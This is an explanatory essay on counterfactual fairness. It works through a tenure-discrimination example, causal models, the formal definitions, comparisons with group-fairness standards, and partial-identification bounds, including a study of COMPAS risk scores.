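# Individual-level counterfactual fairness and the limits of comparators

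## What does a counterfactual fairness question ask?

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging decisions about individual people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. A decision meets the standard if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, such as a different sex or race. The name comes from machine learning, where *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defined the idea mathematically for programs that make predictions about people. The question is older, and in 1996 a US federal appeals court wrote in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (opinion on FindLaw) that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex.

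Two reasonable people can agree on everything in the file and still answer a counterfactual fairness question in opposite ways, as a small example shows.

### Clara, Mike and Vincent

*Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024), a paper on how to test for discrimination, gives the example of a university that grants tenure, a permanent academic post, based only on the number of papers a researcher has published. Clara has published 12. The university denies her tenure, and she claims discrimination. It also denied tenure to Mike, a male researcher who has published 12 papers. Comparing her with Mike doesn't support her claim, because the university made the same decision for both and they have the same record.

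But Clara is a mother, and suppose motherhood led her to publish fewer papers, while fatherhood has no such effect on men. Vincent has 18 papers, and the university has just given him tenure. If Clara would have had Vincent's record without that effect, her claim succeeds. The university's rule and everything known about Clara are the same in both comparisons, which differ only in the man she is compared with.

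Clara is the *complainant*, the person whose treatment is in question. Her sex is the *protected attribute*, a characteristic that the decision should not depend on, usually written $A$. The refusal she received is the *factual outcome*, and what the university would have given her as a man is the *counterfactual outcome*. Nobody can observe this second outcome, so we substitute the outcome of a *comparator*, a real or constructed person from the other group. Mike matches Clara's record as it is, while Vincent matches the record she might have had. Alvarez and Ruggieri do not call either man the correct choice.

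So the dispute depends on how many papers Clara would have published if she were a man. Answering that requires some account of how papers get written and published.

### A model of the case

The standard tool is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, traces the approach to the equations that econometricians wrote in the 1940s and 1950s. A model has three parts: observed variables, such as sex, papers and tenure; *background variables*, written $U$, which nobody has measured and whose causes the model leaves out; and the equations. The equations run only from cause to effect, so sex can affect papers, but adding papers to a file does not change anyone's sex. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine the observed variables.

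A model of this kind also gives a precise meaning to "had she been a man". The modeller makes an *intervention* by replacing the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. In Pearl's account, the counterfactual is the result the altered equations give.

Alvarez and Ruggieri give no equations for Clara. The following two are a stipulation, chosen to reproduce their numbers, and they apply to parents only:

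- Papers = $U - 6$ for a woman, and papers = $U$ for a man.
- The university grants tenure to anyone with 15 papers or more.

Here $U$ stands for everything else that affects a publication record, such as ability, field, co-authors and luck. The model assumes that $U$ would have been the same if Clara had been a man.

The six-paper penalty has some empirical basis, but it is less certain than it looks. Alvarez and Ruggieri based their example on *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia* (2021), in which Morgan, Way and colleagues surveyed 3,064 tenure-track faculty in computer science, business and history and linked the answers to publication records. In computer science, mothers published on average 17.6 fewer papers than fathers in the ten years after a child's birth. For the period since 2000 the gap was 5.4 papers, which is close to six. In business and history the early-career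 gap between mothers and fathers was only 3.5 and 3.1 papers. These are all averages over many people, so we can't tell from them how many papers Clara herself lost.

Even the average effect is disputed. *Parenthood and care in academia* (Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier studies, including comparisons of mothers with fathers, and found effects on publication counts that could not be distinguished from zero. The studies differed so widely that Ruberto and colleagues consider a single pooled figure uninformative. The figure of six is therefore an assumption used for the calculation and should not be treated as a measurement of motherhood's effect.

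### Working out the other outcome

The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction is using the evidence to explain the past, action is imagining the past changed just enough to satisfy the "had she been" condition, and prediction is working out what would follow.

*Abduction* works backwards from the file to Clara's $U$. She is a woman with 12 papers, so $12 = U - 6$ and her $U$ must be 18. *Action* intervenes by changing her sex to "man" and leaving both rules as they are. *Prediction* runs the model forwards with her $U$ of 18. A man with that value publishes 18 papers, which is more than 15, so in this model the university would have granted Clara tenure had she been a man.

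The same steps work on the two men, if both are fathers.

| | Papers published | Inferred $U$ | Actual decision | Papers as the other sex | Decision as the other sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 12 | 18 | denied | 18 | tenure |
| Mike | 12 | 12 | denied | 6 | denied |
| Vincent | 18 | 18 | tenure | 12 | denied |

Mike has the same paper count as Clara, but Vincent is her comparator in the model because he has the same $U$. If Vincent had been a mother, he would have been in exactly Clara's position. Mike would have been refused whether he was a man or a woman, so on this model his sex did not cause his refusal.

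The verdict on Clara would be the same for any penalty of three or more papers, because she would have had at least 15 as a man. If the penalty were two, she would have had 14 as a man, and the university would still have refused her.

Abduction rarely produces a single number like 18. Suppose the penalty varies from mother to mother and nobody knows Clara's. Her 12 papers then fit a $U$ of 14 with a penalty of two, a $U$ of 20 with a penalty of eight, and many combinations in between. Abduction gives each combination a probability, and prediction turns those into a probability that she would have got tenure. The formal definition allows for a probabilistic answer.

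### The definition

Kusner and colleagues write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction or decision, $X$ for the recorded features other than the protected attribute, and $A \leftarrow a$ for an intervention that sets $A$ to the value $a$. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features $x$ and attribute $a$ that a person might have,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

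for every possible decision $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take.

We first infer a person's background variables from everything on record about her, including her actual protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness then requires the chance of each possible decision to be the same whether that attribute keeps its actual value or takes another one.

The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides, so both probabilities concern the woman with 12 papers, and only the subscript differs. For Clara, the chance of tenure is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the university's rule fails.

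The definition compares the chances of each decision, so the two decisions need not match. A university that awarded tenure by lottery would pass, even though Clara might win one draw and lose another. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the same decision in both cases, but they preferred the looser one, partly because they were unsure whether independent randomness of this kind is unfair.

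Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. The university looks only at the paper count, which the attribute does affect. It could instead base tenure on an estimate of $U$, which the attribute does not affect. In this model, that means crediting each mother with six papers, so Clara would score 18 whether she were a woman or a man.

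### "Everything else the same"

Many statements of counterfactual fairness make the mistake of holding everything but the person's group constant. A survey of image-recognition research, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), defines the idea using a world where the person belonged to another group and all other non-protected attributes stayed constant. The appeals court in Carson's case likewise asked what the employer would have done had "everything else had remained the same". Read literally, both versions hold Clara's paper count at 12 and compare her with Mike.

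The 2017 definition holds fixed only what does not depend on the protected attribute, so anything the attribute affects must be worked out again. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, illustrate this with a 27-year-old man who earns 65,000 a year and has a 60 per cent chance of getting a loan. Because sex influences job opportunities, this person would probably have earned a different amount as a woman, so changing his sex while keeping his income the same would not answer the counterfactual question. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, read the definition the same way. In their example, women face barriers in early schooling that lower their entrance exam scores, so changing an applicant's sex can also change her score.

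### Three nearby standards

Counterfactual fairness competes with several simpler standards, and the Clara case separates it from each of them.

The university already leaves the protected attribute out of the inputs, an approach called *fairness through unawareness*, but its rule still rejects Clara for lacking papers she would have had if she were a man. The repaired rule, which credits mothers with six papers, has to use sex as an input.

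*Individual fairness* means treating similar people similarly, so it depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure is the paper count, then Clara and Mike are similar and the university has treated them similarly.

*Demographic parity* requires equal success rates across groups, but it constrains only the totals. Zhang and colleagues point out that a university could reach the right proportion by admitting the women who faced the fewest barriers and leaving out the rest.

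Researchers disagree about how much this last distinction matters. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any rule with equal group rates needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the two standards coincide only under strong causal assumptions.

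Clara's university illustrates Silva's point. Suppose it gives tenure to the top third of mothers and the top third of fathers, and $U$ has the same spread in both groups. The tenure rates are then equal. If every mother loses exactly six papers, the mothers' ranking stays the same, so anyone in the top third as a woman would also be there as a man, and the rule is counterfactually fair as well. Now suppose the loss varies, with some mothers losing nothing and others losing ten papers. The rates are still equal, but a woman who lost ten papers may fall outside the top third of mothers when she would have been well inside the top third of fathers. Silva seems plainly right on this point. Equal rates were enough in the first case only because the model assumed that one background number stays the same between a person's actual life and the counterfactual one.

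Clara's model makes that assumption too, and her file cannot confirm it. The file contains 12 papers. The model's figure of 18, which nobody has observed, comes from adding back a six-paper penalty that somebody chose. Vincent did publish 18 papers, but that doesn't show how many Clara would have published as a man. Kusner and colleagues concede that such equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. They advise treating the equations as provisional conjectures. If the university's lawyer proposed a penalty of two papers instead of six, then under the model Clara would have lost as a man too, and nothing in her record would prove the lawyer wrong.

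## Why is the question about one person and not a group?

Clara claims that the university denied her tenure because of her sex. It would be easier to ask how the university treats women in general, since anyone with its records can count the women and men it has tenured, and an experiment can estimate how much sex changes an applicant's chances on average. But these figures can show no difference between women and men even if Clara's claim is true.

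### What an average can hide

Kusner and colleagues considered a simpler requirement that uses only the average effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between setting everyone's protected attribute to one value and setting it to the other. They rejected it because the average effect can be zero even when a decision-maker strongly favours half the people and strongly disfavours the other half.

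Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply to a university. Their files are equally good and would look the same whatever the applicants' sex. Two reviewers, Hall and Moss, each take 25 women's files and 25 men's files at random. Hall admits only men, and Moss admits only women.

| Reviewer | Admits | Refuses | Admissions if all applicants were women | Admissions if all applicants were men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
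| Hall | 25 men | 25 women | 0 | 50 |
| Moss | 25 women | 25 men | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 50 people | 50 people | 50 | 50 |

Women and men have the same success rate, and the average effect of sex is zero. Yet all 100 decisions depend on the applicant's sex. A woman whom Hall refused would have been admitted if she had been a man, and her complaint is not answered by the fact that Moss refused a man who would have been admitted as a woman.

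Real decisions probably don't cancel out this neatly. But as Kusner and colleagues point out, anyone who says that an average conceals no such cancellation is implicitly making a claim about individual counterfactual outcomes.

In a large institution, whole departments could take the place of Hall and Moss. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 per cent of its 8,442 male applicants for graduate study and 35 per cent of its 4,321 female applicants. When statisticians compared the sexes within each department, the difference was no longer significant, because women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) warn about a common causal measure for such cases that averages the direct effect of sex on admission over the departments. If one department favours men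 and another favours women, that measure can be zero.

### Two people with the same score

Comparing Clara only with men who have her record, which in the tenure case means Mike, would still address a different question from hers. Kusner and colleagues show this with a thought experiment.

Suppose a recorded score follows the equation $X = A + U$, where the protected attribute $A$ is 0 or 1. A program predicts $\lambda U$, where $\lambda$ is positive. Since $A$ has no effect on $U$, the program is counterfactually fair. Two people, Ines and Tom, both score 5.

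| | $A$ | $U$ | Score | Prediction | Score in the other group | Prediction in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 5 | 5 | $5\lambda$ | 6 | $5\lambda$ |
| Tom | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4\lambda$ | 4 | $4\lambda$ |

Tom would have received $4\lambda$ in either group. His prediction is lower than Ines's because membership of his group added a point to his score, so he reached 5 with less $U$ than she needed. An investigator who matched people on their scores would compare the two and might wrongly conclude that the program penalises Tom's group.

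The general formula takes one line. People with attribute $a$ and score $x$ must have $U = x - a$, so the difference between the two groups at the same score is

$$\lambda(x - a) - \lambda(x - a') = \lambda(a' - a).$$

With $a = 1$ and $a' = 0$ this gives $-\lambda$, which agrees with the table. Kusner and colleagues print the result as $\lambda(a - a')$, with the sign reversed. The error doesn't affect their argument, which only requires the difference to be nonzero.

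The same problem arises with Clara and Mike. The repaired tenure rule, which credits each mother with six papers, gives Clara tenure and refuses Mike. Comparing people with the same number of papers would make this look like discrimination against men, but Mike would also have been refused if he were a woman. The same comparison would make the university's original rule look fair, even though it wrongly denies Clara tenure.

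Silva calls the difference in such comparisons nonsensical as a causal effect, because the same person would not generally have the same score in both cases. I would put it less strongly for the complainant's purposes. The comparison with Mike doesn't show what would have happened to Clara, but it does show whether the university treats equal records equally, and a court may well want to know that.

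### The closest possible comparator

Alvarez and Ruggieri start instead from the observation that no one is more similar to a person than that person herself, so testing for discrimination means trying to imagine how she would have fared "in another life". On this view, the ideal comparator for Clara is Clara herself as a man, rather than Mike or Vincent.

The observation is trivially true of the actual Clara, as they admit. It applies to the imagined Clara only if similarity means sharing whatever sex did not affect, which the model represents by keeping $U$ at 18. If similarity means having the same record, Mike is closer to the actual Clara than her counterfactual self is, because a male Clara would have 18 papers in the model.

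Even with that addition, the argument identifies the ideal comparator for Clara, the male Clara, but we have no way to observe him. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept this too, and use another individual as a substitute. Vincent is useful as evidence only if he resembles the male Clara, and we cannot check whether he does.

### How individual is the definition?

Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness an individual-level definition, but the formula refers to a person only through her recorded features. Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* that a total causal effect covers the whole population, while a counterfactual effect covers the sub-population that shares the observed facts. For Clara, that sub-population is every woman with 12 papers.

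Suppose Hall and Moss's files don't record who reviewed them. A woman then has a one-in-two chance of admission, and she would have the same chance as a man, so the two reviewers together satisfy the definition. If the files do name the reviewer, the woman whom Hall refused had no chance of admission but would certainly have been admitted as a man, so the definition is no longer satisfied. The definition can therefore detect opposite biases that cancel out in an average only if the record distinguishes the people affected by each one.

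Plecko and Bareinboim (2022) raised this kind of objection in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. They distinguish a unit-level requirement, that the difference be zero for every person, from a population-level one, which allows differences to cancel across people. Silva replied that the two requirements differ only in "essentially useless scenarios", such as a program that adds different random noise in each case. He has a good point about programs, since one that uses only variables unaffected by the protected attribute can't behave like Hall and Moss. But human reviewers can, and Silva himself says that he and his co-authors wanted to design predictors and had little interest in diagnosing existing decisions, whereas a complainant is asking for a diagnosis.

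*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) shows that the individual and distributional readings are equivalent when the background variables, $U$, can be worked out exactly from a person's features and group. If the penalty is fixed at six papers, every mother with 12 papers has a $U$ of 18, so a result for one holds for all of them. If the penalty varies, mothers with 12 papers differ in their background variables. In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) accordingly say that the definition captures individual-level fairness only under certain assumptions.

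### Does it reduce to equal group rates?

If the individual question always had the same answer as a comparison of group success rates, the causal model would be unnecessary. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that the two are equivalent, and their proof is short enough to try on Clara's university.

In the version where the university tenures the top third of mothers and the top third of fathers, the proof uses the rule's own output as the background variable $U$, which is 1 for everyone who got tenure and 0 for everyone else. Because the rates are equal, $U$ is statistically independent of sex. The new rule grants tenure to anyone whose $U$ is 1. Changing Clara's sex in this model leaves her $U$ at 0, so the university refuses her either way and the rule passes.

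Rosenblatt and Witter's proof does not involve where Clara would have ranked among the fathers. Silva objects that it treats a mathematical construct as a real cause of people's records. Rosenblatt and Witter are open about building a causal model of their own choice, and they acknowledge an earlier result that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the model. Their result is therefore much weaker than their title implies, and it gives Clara no reason to accept equal tenure rates as an answer.

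Silva also gives a counterexample with bell-shaped scores, standardised within each group so that both groups have the same distribution. If scores as a woman and as a man are perfectly correlated, a woman one standard deviation above the women's average would also be one standard deviation above the men's average as a man. If the correlation is 0.5, her expected score as a man is only half a standard deviation above the men's average, with a wide spread around that. The group distributions are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to work out which case applies to her.

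The opposite claim, that counterfactual fairness guarantees equal group rates, is true under certain conditions, which Kusner and colleagues had already stated as Lemma 2 in their original supplement. Assuming the background variables are independent of the protected attribute, the rates are equal if a person's features and group fully determine the background variables that the rule uses, and if any observed variables it uses are independent of the protected attribute once those background variables are known. The repaired tenure rule meets these conditions when every mother loses exactly six papers and $U$ has the same spread among mothers and fathers.

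The first condition is easy to break. Suppose $U$ is 10 or 20 with equal probability for everyone, fathers lose no papers, and mothers lose either none or ten, again with equal probability. A mother with ten papers could have a $U$ of 10 and no loss or a $U$ of 20 and a loss of ten, so the best estimate of her $U$ is 15. If the university tenures everyone with an estimated $U$ of at least 15, it tenures three-quarters of mothers and half of fathers. If it raises the bar to 16, it tenures a quarter of mothers and still half of fathers. This rule isn't strictly counterfactually fair either, because the estimate depends on sex, but a real university would have only an estimate.

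Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates for men and women if no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. Under that condition, Berkeley's unequal rates would violate counterfactual fairness even if every department ignored sex, because some women would have applied to different departments had they been men. Kusner and colleagues offer a variant that treats such a choice as acceptable.

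*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still reports the claim of equivalence as an established result, even after Silva's reply. Other recent work has described the relationship more precisely.

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the title question on photographs of faces. They used an image editor to change features such as beards and jawlines, had people discard the bad edits, and kept 230 images from one collection and 144 from another. They then trained programs to give the same answer before and after the edit. In the first collection, where the task was to recognise blond hair, one training method cut the share of answers that changed from 10.3 to 2.5 per cent. But among people with the same true hair colour, the gap between men and women in how often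 the program gave a particular answer rose from 47 to 51 percentage points.

Jung and colleagues attribute this result to the program's reliance on traits such as hair length, which correlates with sex but is not changed by the edit. Their explanation depends on the assumption that facial sex characteristics do not cause hair length, which is reasonable for jawlines. Someone who thinks sex includes the social expectations that come with it would want the edited person to have different hair, and the same program might then also fail the individual test.

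In the model used by Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to groups having equal distributions of predictions *within each level* of the background variable, which is stricter than equality overall. For Clara's university, mothers with a $U$ of 18 must have the same distribution of predictions as fathers with a $U$ of 18, and likewise at every other level. The individual question thus becomes a question about a group, but identifying that group from the records requires a causal model.

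A drawback of this version is that it compares people of equal ability instead of following one person with all her particular circumstances. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that ability can be recovered from a student's features and group. When they switch the group, they redraw the student's luck, such as a noisy neighbour during homework. In Clara's model, luck was part of the $U$ that stayed fixed.

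### What group measures are good for

Group measures are useful in their own right. A regulator deciding whether to ban a tenure rule needs to know how much it lowers women's chances, not which women lost out. Group rates can also be calculated directly from the records, without inferring anyone's $U$. And a single refusal is weak evidence of unfairness. Alvarez and Ruggieri defend the individual question, but they still compare probabilities of success and not just two people's results, arguing that nobody would call a coin unfair after one throw.

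Group measures also work better when positions are scarce. If the university has one post, giving it to Clara means refusing Vincent. Silva notes that the original definition was deliberately designed to consider each person separately, and that a college may have further aims when it allocates places, such as a minimum intake from a particular background.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, goes further and argues that the two approaches do not conflict in principle. By individual fairness he means treating similar people similarly. Suppose a college believes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It could use a group measure and equalise admission rates, or keep an individual measure and count a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. Both responses assume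 that adversity caused the gap, and a college that attributed the gap to free choices would have reason to reject both. Binns thinks most disputes between supporters of the two approaches are about unstated beliefs of this kind.

He adds that individual fairness still generalises about a group, though a smaller one, because anyone with the same features gets the same result. Treating somebody truly as an individual would mean looking at her case afresh, including facts that no one thought to record.

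Binns is persuasive about principles, and his second argument also applies to counterfactual fairness, as the woman in Hall's pile shows. But his SAT example shows why Clara's question still matters. The 100-point adjustment is an average, so an applicant who lost nothing to adversity gains 100 points, and one who lost 200 gets only half back. The college may reasonably accept those errors because they balance out over thousands of applicants, but nothing offsets the error for the applicant who is still 100 points short.

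## Why can nobody observe both outcomes for one person, and what can data still say?

Binns's college could not correct its adjustment for one applicant by keeping better records of test scores. The amount adversity lowered her score is the difference between the score she would have got without it and the score she got, and the college can only record the second.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. In his notation, each person has two *potential outcomes*, one for each condition they might have been in. For Clara these are $Y_w$, the university's decision on her as a woman, and $Y_m$, its decision on her as a man. The effect of sex on her case is the difference between them, and nobody can observe it because the university has only decided on her as a woman.

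| | Decision as a woman | Decision as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | denied | ? |
| Mike | ? | denied |
| Vincent | ? | tenure |

Half the entries are missing, and a larger sample would not help, since each new person adds one known entry and one unknown.

Holland was thinking of treatments such as a teaching programme and did not count race or gender as causes. Fairness researchers use the notation for race and gender anyway. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, apply it to a woman an employer turned down and remark that observing her other outcome would require going back in time and changing her sex.

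### Holland's two ways round the problem

People often draw conclusions about single cases. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on believes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland points out that this belief depends on assumptions, which become apparent if the light has been flickering by itself all evening.

Holland's *scientific solution* is to assume that another observation can replace the missing one. It may be an earlier observation of the same thing, provided that its response doesn't change over time and the earlier trial had no lasting effect on it. Or it may be an observation of a different thing that would respond in the same way, an assumption Holland calls *unit homogeneity*. Laboratory scientists prepare their samples to look identical to make this assumption plausible, but that doesn't prove it. Anyone who offers Vincent as Clara's comparator is assuming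 unit homogeneity, meaning that the university would have treated Clara as it treated Vincent if she had been a man, and Vincent as it treated Clara if he had been a mother.

The *statistical solution* is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on one person. An experiment can do this by assigning people to the two conditions at random. Holland concedes that if the effect varies a lot from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest.

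An average effect applies to each person if the effect is the same for everyone. Holland suggests partly checking this by splitting the population into subgroups and seeing whether their averages differ. But the effect can hardly ever be the same for everyone when the decision is yes or no. Changing one person's sex either gets her the job, loses her the job or makes no difference. If men's success rate is 20 points higher than women's, no individual has an effect of 20 points.

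### Two explanations for the same frequencies

More applicants would not solve the problem. Hall and Moss, the two reviewers who each admit only one sex, together admitted half the women and half the men. Two other reviewers, one who admits everybody and one who admits nobody, would have produced the same totals without considering sex.

We can write both explanations as models. Let $U$ be the result of a fair coin flip, 1 or 0, that decides which reviewer gets the file. In the *sex-blind model*, the decision equals $U$ for everyone. In the *reversing model*, it equals $U$ for men and $1-U$ for women.

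| | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Sex-blind model, $U=1$ | admitted | admitted |
| Sex-blind model, $U=0$ | refused | refused |
| Reversing model, $U=1$ | admitted | refused |
| Reversing model, $U=0$ | refused | admitted |

Both models predict that the university admits half the men and half the women. They also predict the same results for any experiment. If somebody could assign sex at random, half of each group would still get in. Yet sex affects nobody's outcome in the sex-blind model and everybody's in the reversing model. With data on a million more applicants, we could estimate the admission rates more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which model was right.

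*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents Pearl's construction as a game of guessing a coin toss. In the first version, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. In the second, the guess is ignored and the player wins whenever the coin lands heads. Players win half the time in both versions, but changing the guess would always change the result in the first and never in the second.

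A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions fix its value uniquely. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that a quantity is not identifiable if two models share the same causal diagram and the same frequencies but give it different values. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) applies this test to the question of which counterfactual claims all possible experiments together could settle. Here, those experiments could not settle whether sex changed the decision on a given applicant.

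### Equal chances or equal decisions

The reversing model satisfies the definition of counterfactual fairness even though every decision would have gone the other way. Hall and Moss also satisfied the definition when their files named no reviewer.

The stricter version that Kusner and colleagues considered would catch this. It requires

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) \mid A = a, X = x) = 1,$$

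so the two decisions must be equal in each case, with the same $U$ on both sides. The original definition requires only equality *in distribution*, meaning that the two sets of chances match. The probability in the stricter formula is 1 in the sex-blind model and 0 in the reversing model.

The two versions coincide for the programs that Kusner and colleagues train, which use only $U$ and features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Their claim that the versions coincide for any program that is a fixed function of $U$ and $X$ is slightly too broad, since a program could use a sex-affected feature the way the reversing model uses sex.

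The stricter version is closer to what a complainant wants to know, but no data can confirm that a decision-maker like this university meets it. The original definition is easier to check when the file records only a person's sex and sex is unrelated to the other causes of the decision, because it then compares the observed success rates of men and women.

That advantage disappears once the file includes something that sex affects. Suppose half the mothers at Clara's university have 6 papers and half have 12, while half the fathers have 12 and half have 18. One explanation is that every mother loses six papers. Clara, with 12, would then have had 18 as a man, like Vincent, and the university would have given her tenure. Another explanation is that some mothers lose twelve papers and others lose none. The mothers with 6 papers would then have had 18 as men, and Clara would have had 12 either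 way, like Mike. Both explanations imply an average loss of six papers and the same frequencies in the records. Vincent is the right comparator under rank preservation, the assumption that people would hold the same relative position in the other group, but the records don't show whether that assumption is true.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that observational data and a causal diagram are never enough to calculate the measures that counterfactual fairness is based on, even if the diagram is correct and there are no hidden common causes.

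### What the frequencies rule out

Data may rule out many answers even when they cannot determine the correct one. Suppose a firm hires 60 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants, and sex is unrelated to everything else that affects hiring, as if assigned by lottery. The firm would then have hired 60 per cent of the women had they been men.

Every applicant belongs to one of four types: the firm would hire them either way, only as a man, only as a woman, or not at all. *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000) uses the same division for treatments and responses. The background variables, however complicated, can only determine which of the four types a person belongs to.

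Let $b$ be the percentage whom the firm would hire either way.

- The firm hires 60 per cent of people as men, so $60-b$ per cent get the job only as men.
- It hires 40 per cent of people as women, so $40-b$ per cent get it only as women.
- The four shares add up to 100, which leaves $b$ per cent who would never get it.

None of these shares can be negative, so $b$ lies between 0 and 40. The share who would get the job only as men therefore lies between 20 and 60 per cent. Dividing this share by 60 per cent, the share of women the firm rejects, gives the chance that a given rejected woman would have got the job as a man.

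| Either way | Only as a man | Only as a woman | Never | Chance for a rejected woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 1/3 |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 2/3 |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1 |

All three rows fit the firm's records exactly. The probability that this woman lost the job because of her sex is somewhere between one third and one, so a tribunal could not tell from these figures whether sex was more likely than not the reason.

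*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) explains the gap by counting. Four shares that must add up to 100 per cent leave three free numbers, and the data fix only two, leaving $b$ unknown. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a formula for the share of people whose outcome would flip, which here is $100-2b$ per cent. So sex decides the outcome for at least a fifth of this firm's applicants and possibly for all of them.

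If $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the success rates for men and women, the chance for a rejected woman lies between

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_m - p_w)}{1-p_w} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\min(p_m,\; 1-p_w)}{1-p_w}.$$

How much this helps depends on the acceptance rates. If 90 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women are accepted, the chance that a rejected woman would have been accepted as a man is at least 89 per cent, so the statistics alone make a strong case for every rejected woman. If both rates are 50 per cent, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1, so the statistics don't help her. In that case, the sex-blind model gives a chance of 0 and the reversing model gives a chance of 1.

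One of two ways to narrow the range is to add an assumption. If the firm never favours women, nobody gets the job only as a woman, so $b$ is 40 and the chance is exactly one third. Pearl calls this kind of assumption *monotonicity* and notes that data can sometimes refute it. The data can't refute it here, but a single manager who prefers women would make it false.

The other way is to record more about each case. Suppose the firm assigns applicants at random to two equally large departments. The first hires all the men and 60 per cent of the women, and the second hires 20 per cent of each, so the overall rates are still 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. A woman whom the first department rejected would certainly have got the job as a man, because it hires every man. For a woman whom the second rejected, the chance that she would have got the job as a man is at most a quarter.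 Recording the department therefore settles the question for some women, which adding more applicants without recording their departments could not do.

### An application to criminal risk scores

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) looked for such ranges in real records. They studied COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using data published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016. They reduced every variable to two values: race (African-American or not), age (under or over 30), sex (female or male), charge (misdemeanour or felony), prior offences (two or fewer, or more than two) and COMPAS score (five or lower, or above five).

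In the first of two stages, the researchers ran a search algorithm that works out possible causal arrows from the statistical relations between variables, and used background knowledge to choose among the diagrams it allowed. For instance, they ruled out arrows between age, sex and race, and arrows from a person's criminal record back to any of these. Hidden common causes remained possible.

They then generated thousands of complete models that fit both the diagram and the data, and calculated the counterfactual quantity in each. A hidden variable could take infinitely many values, but they prove that a limited number is enough to represent the data and the counterfactual quantity. For sex, the minimum is 65 values, and they used 70. They discarded the first 2,000 rounds of sampling, kept the next 4,000, and reported the range that held the middle 95 per cent of the results. In a trial on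 50,000 simulated records, these ranges contained the known correct answers.

For women, the question was how much the chance of a high score would change if the defendant had been a man.

| Woman's record | Change in the chance of a high score |
|---|---|
| At most two priors, misdemeanour | +0.08 to +0.47 |
| At most two priors, felony | −0.06 to +0.31 |
| More than two priors, misdemeanour | −0.36 to +0.07 |
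| More than two priors, felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Rho and colleagues conclude that a woman with few priors would probably have scored higher as a man, and that a woman with more than two priors would probably have scored lower. Their set-up makes this result likely in advance, so it is less of a discovery about COMPAS than it appears. Their diagram has no direct arrow from sex to the score, so changing a woman's sex can change her score only through her record. Each variable has just two values, so if the record changes, it can only get worse for a woman with few priors and a misdemeanour, and only get better for a woman with many priors and a felony. If worse records raise scores, we should expect a plus sign in the top row and a minus sign in the bottom one.

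The intervals are also Bayesian, so their ends depend on how much weight the method gives to each model that fits, unlike worst-case bounds such as the range from one third to one. In the hiring example, if every value of $b$ from 0 to 40 is equally likely, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.35 to 0.98. A method that gave most of its weight to values near 40 would produce an interval close to one third. Both methods fit the firm's records perfectly, so records of more applicants would never show which weighting was better. Rho and colleagues say that taking the smallest and largest sampled values would approximate the worst case.

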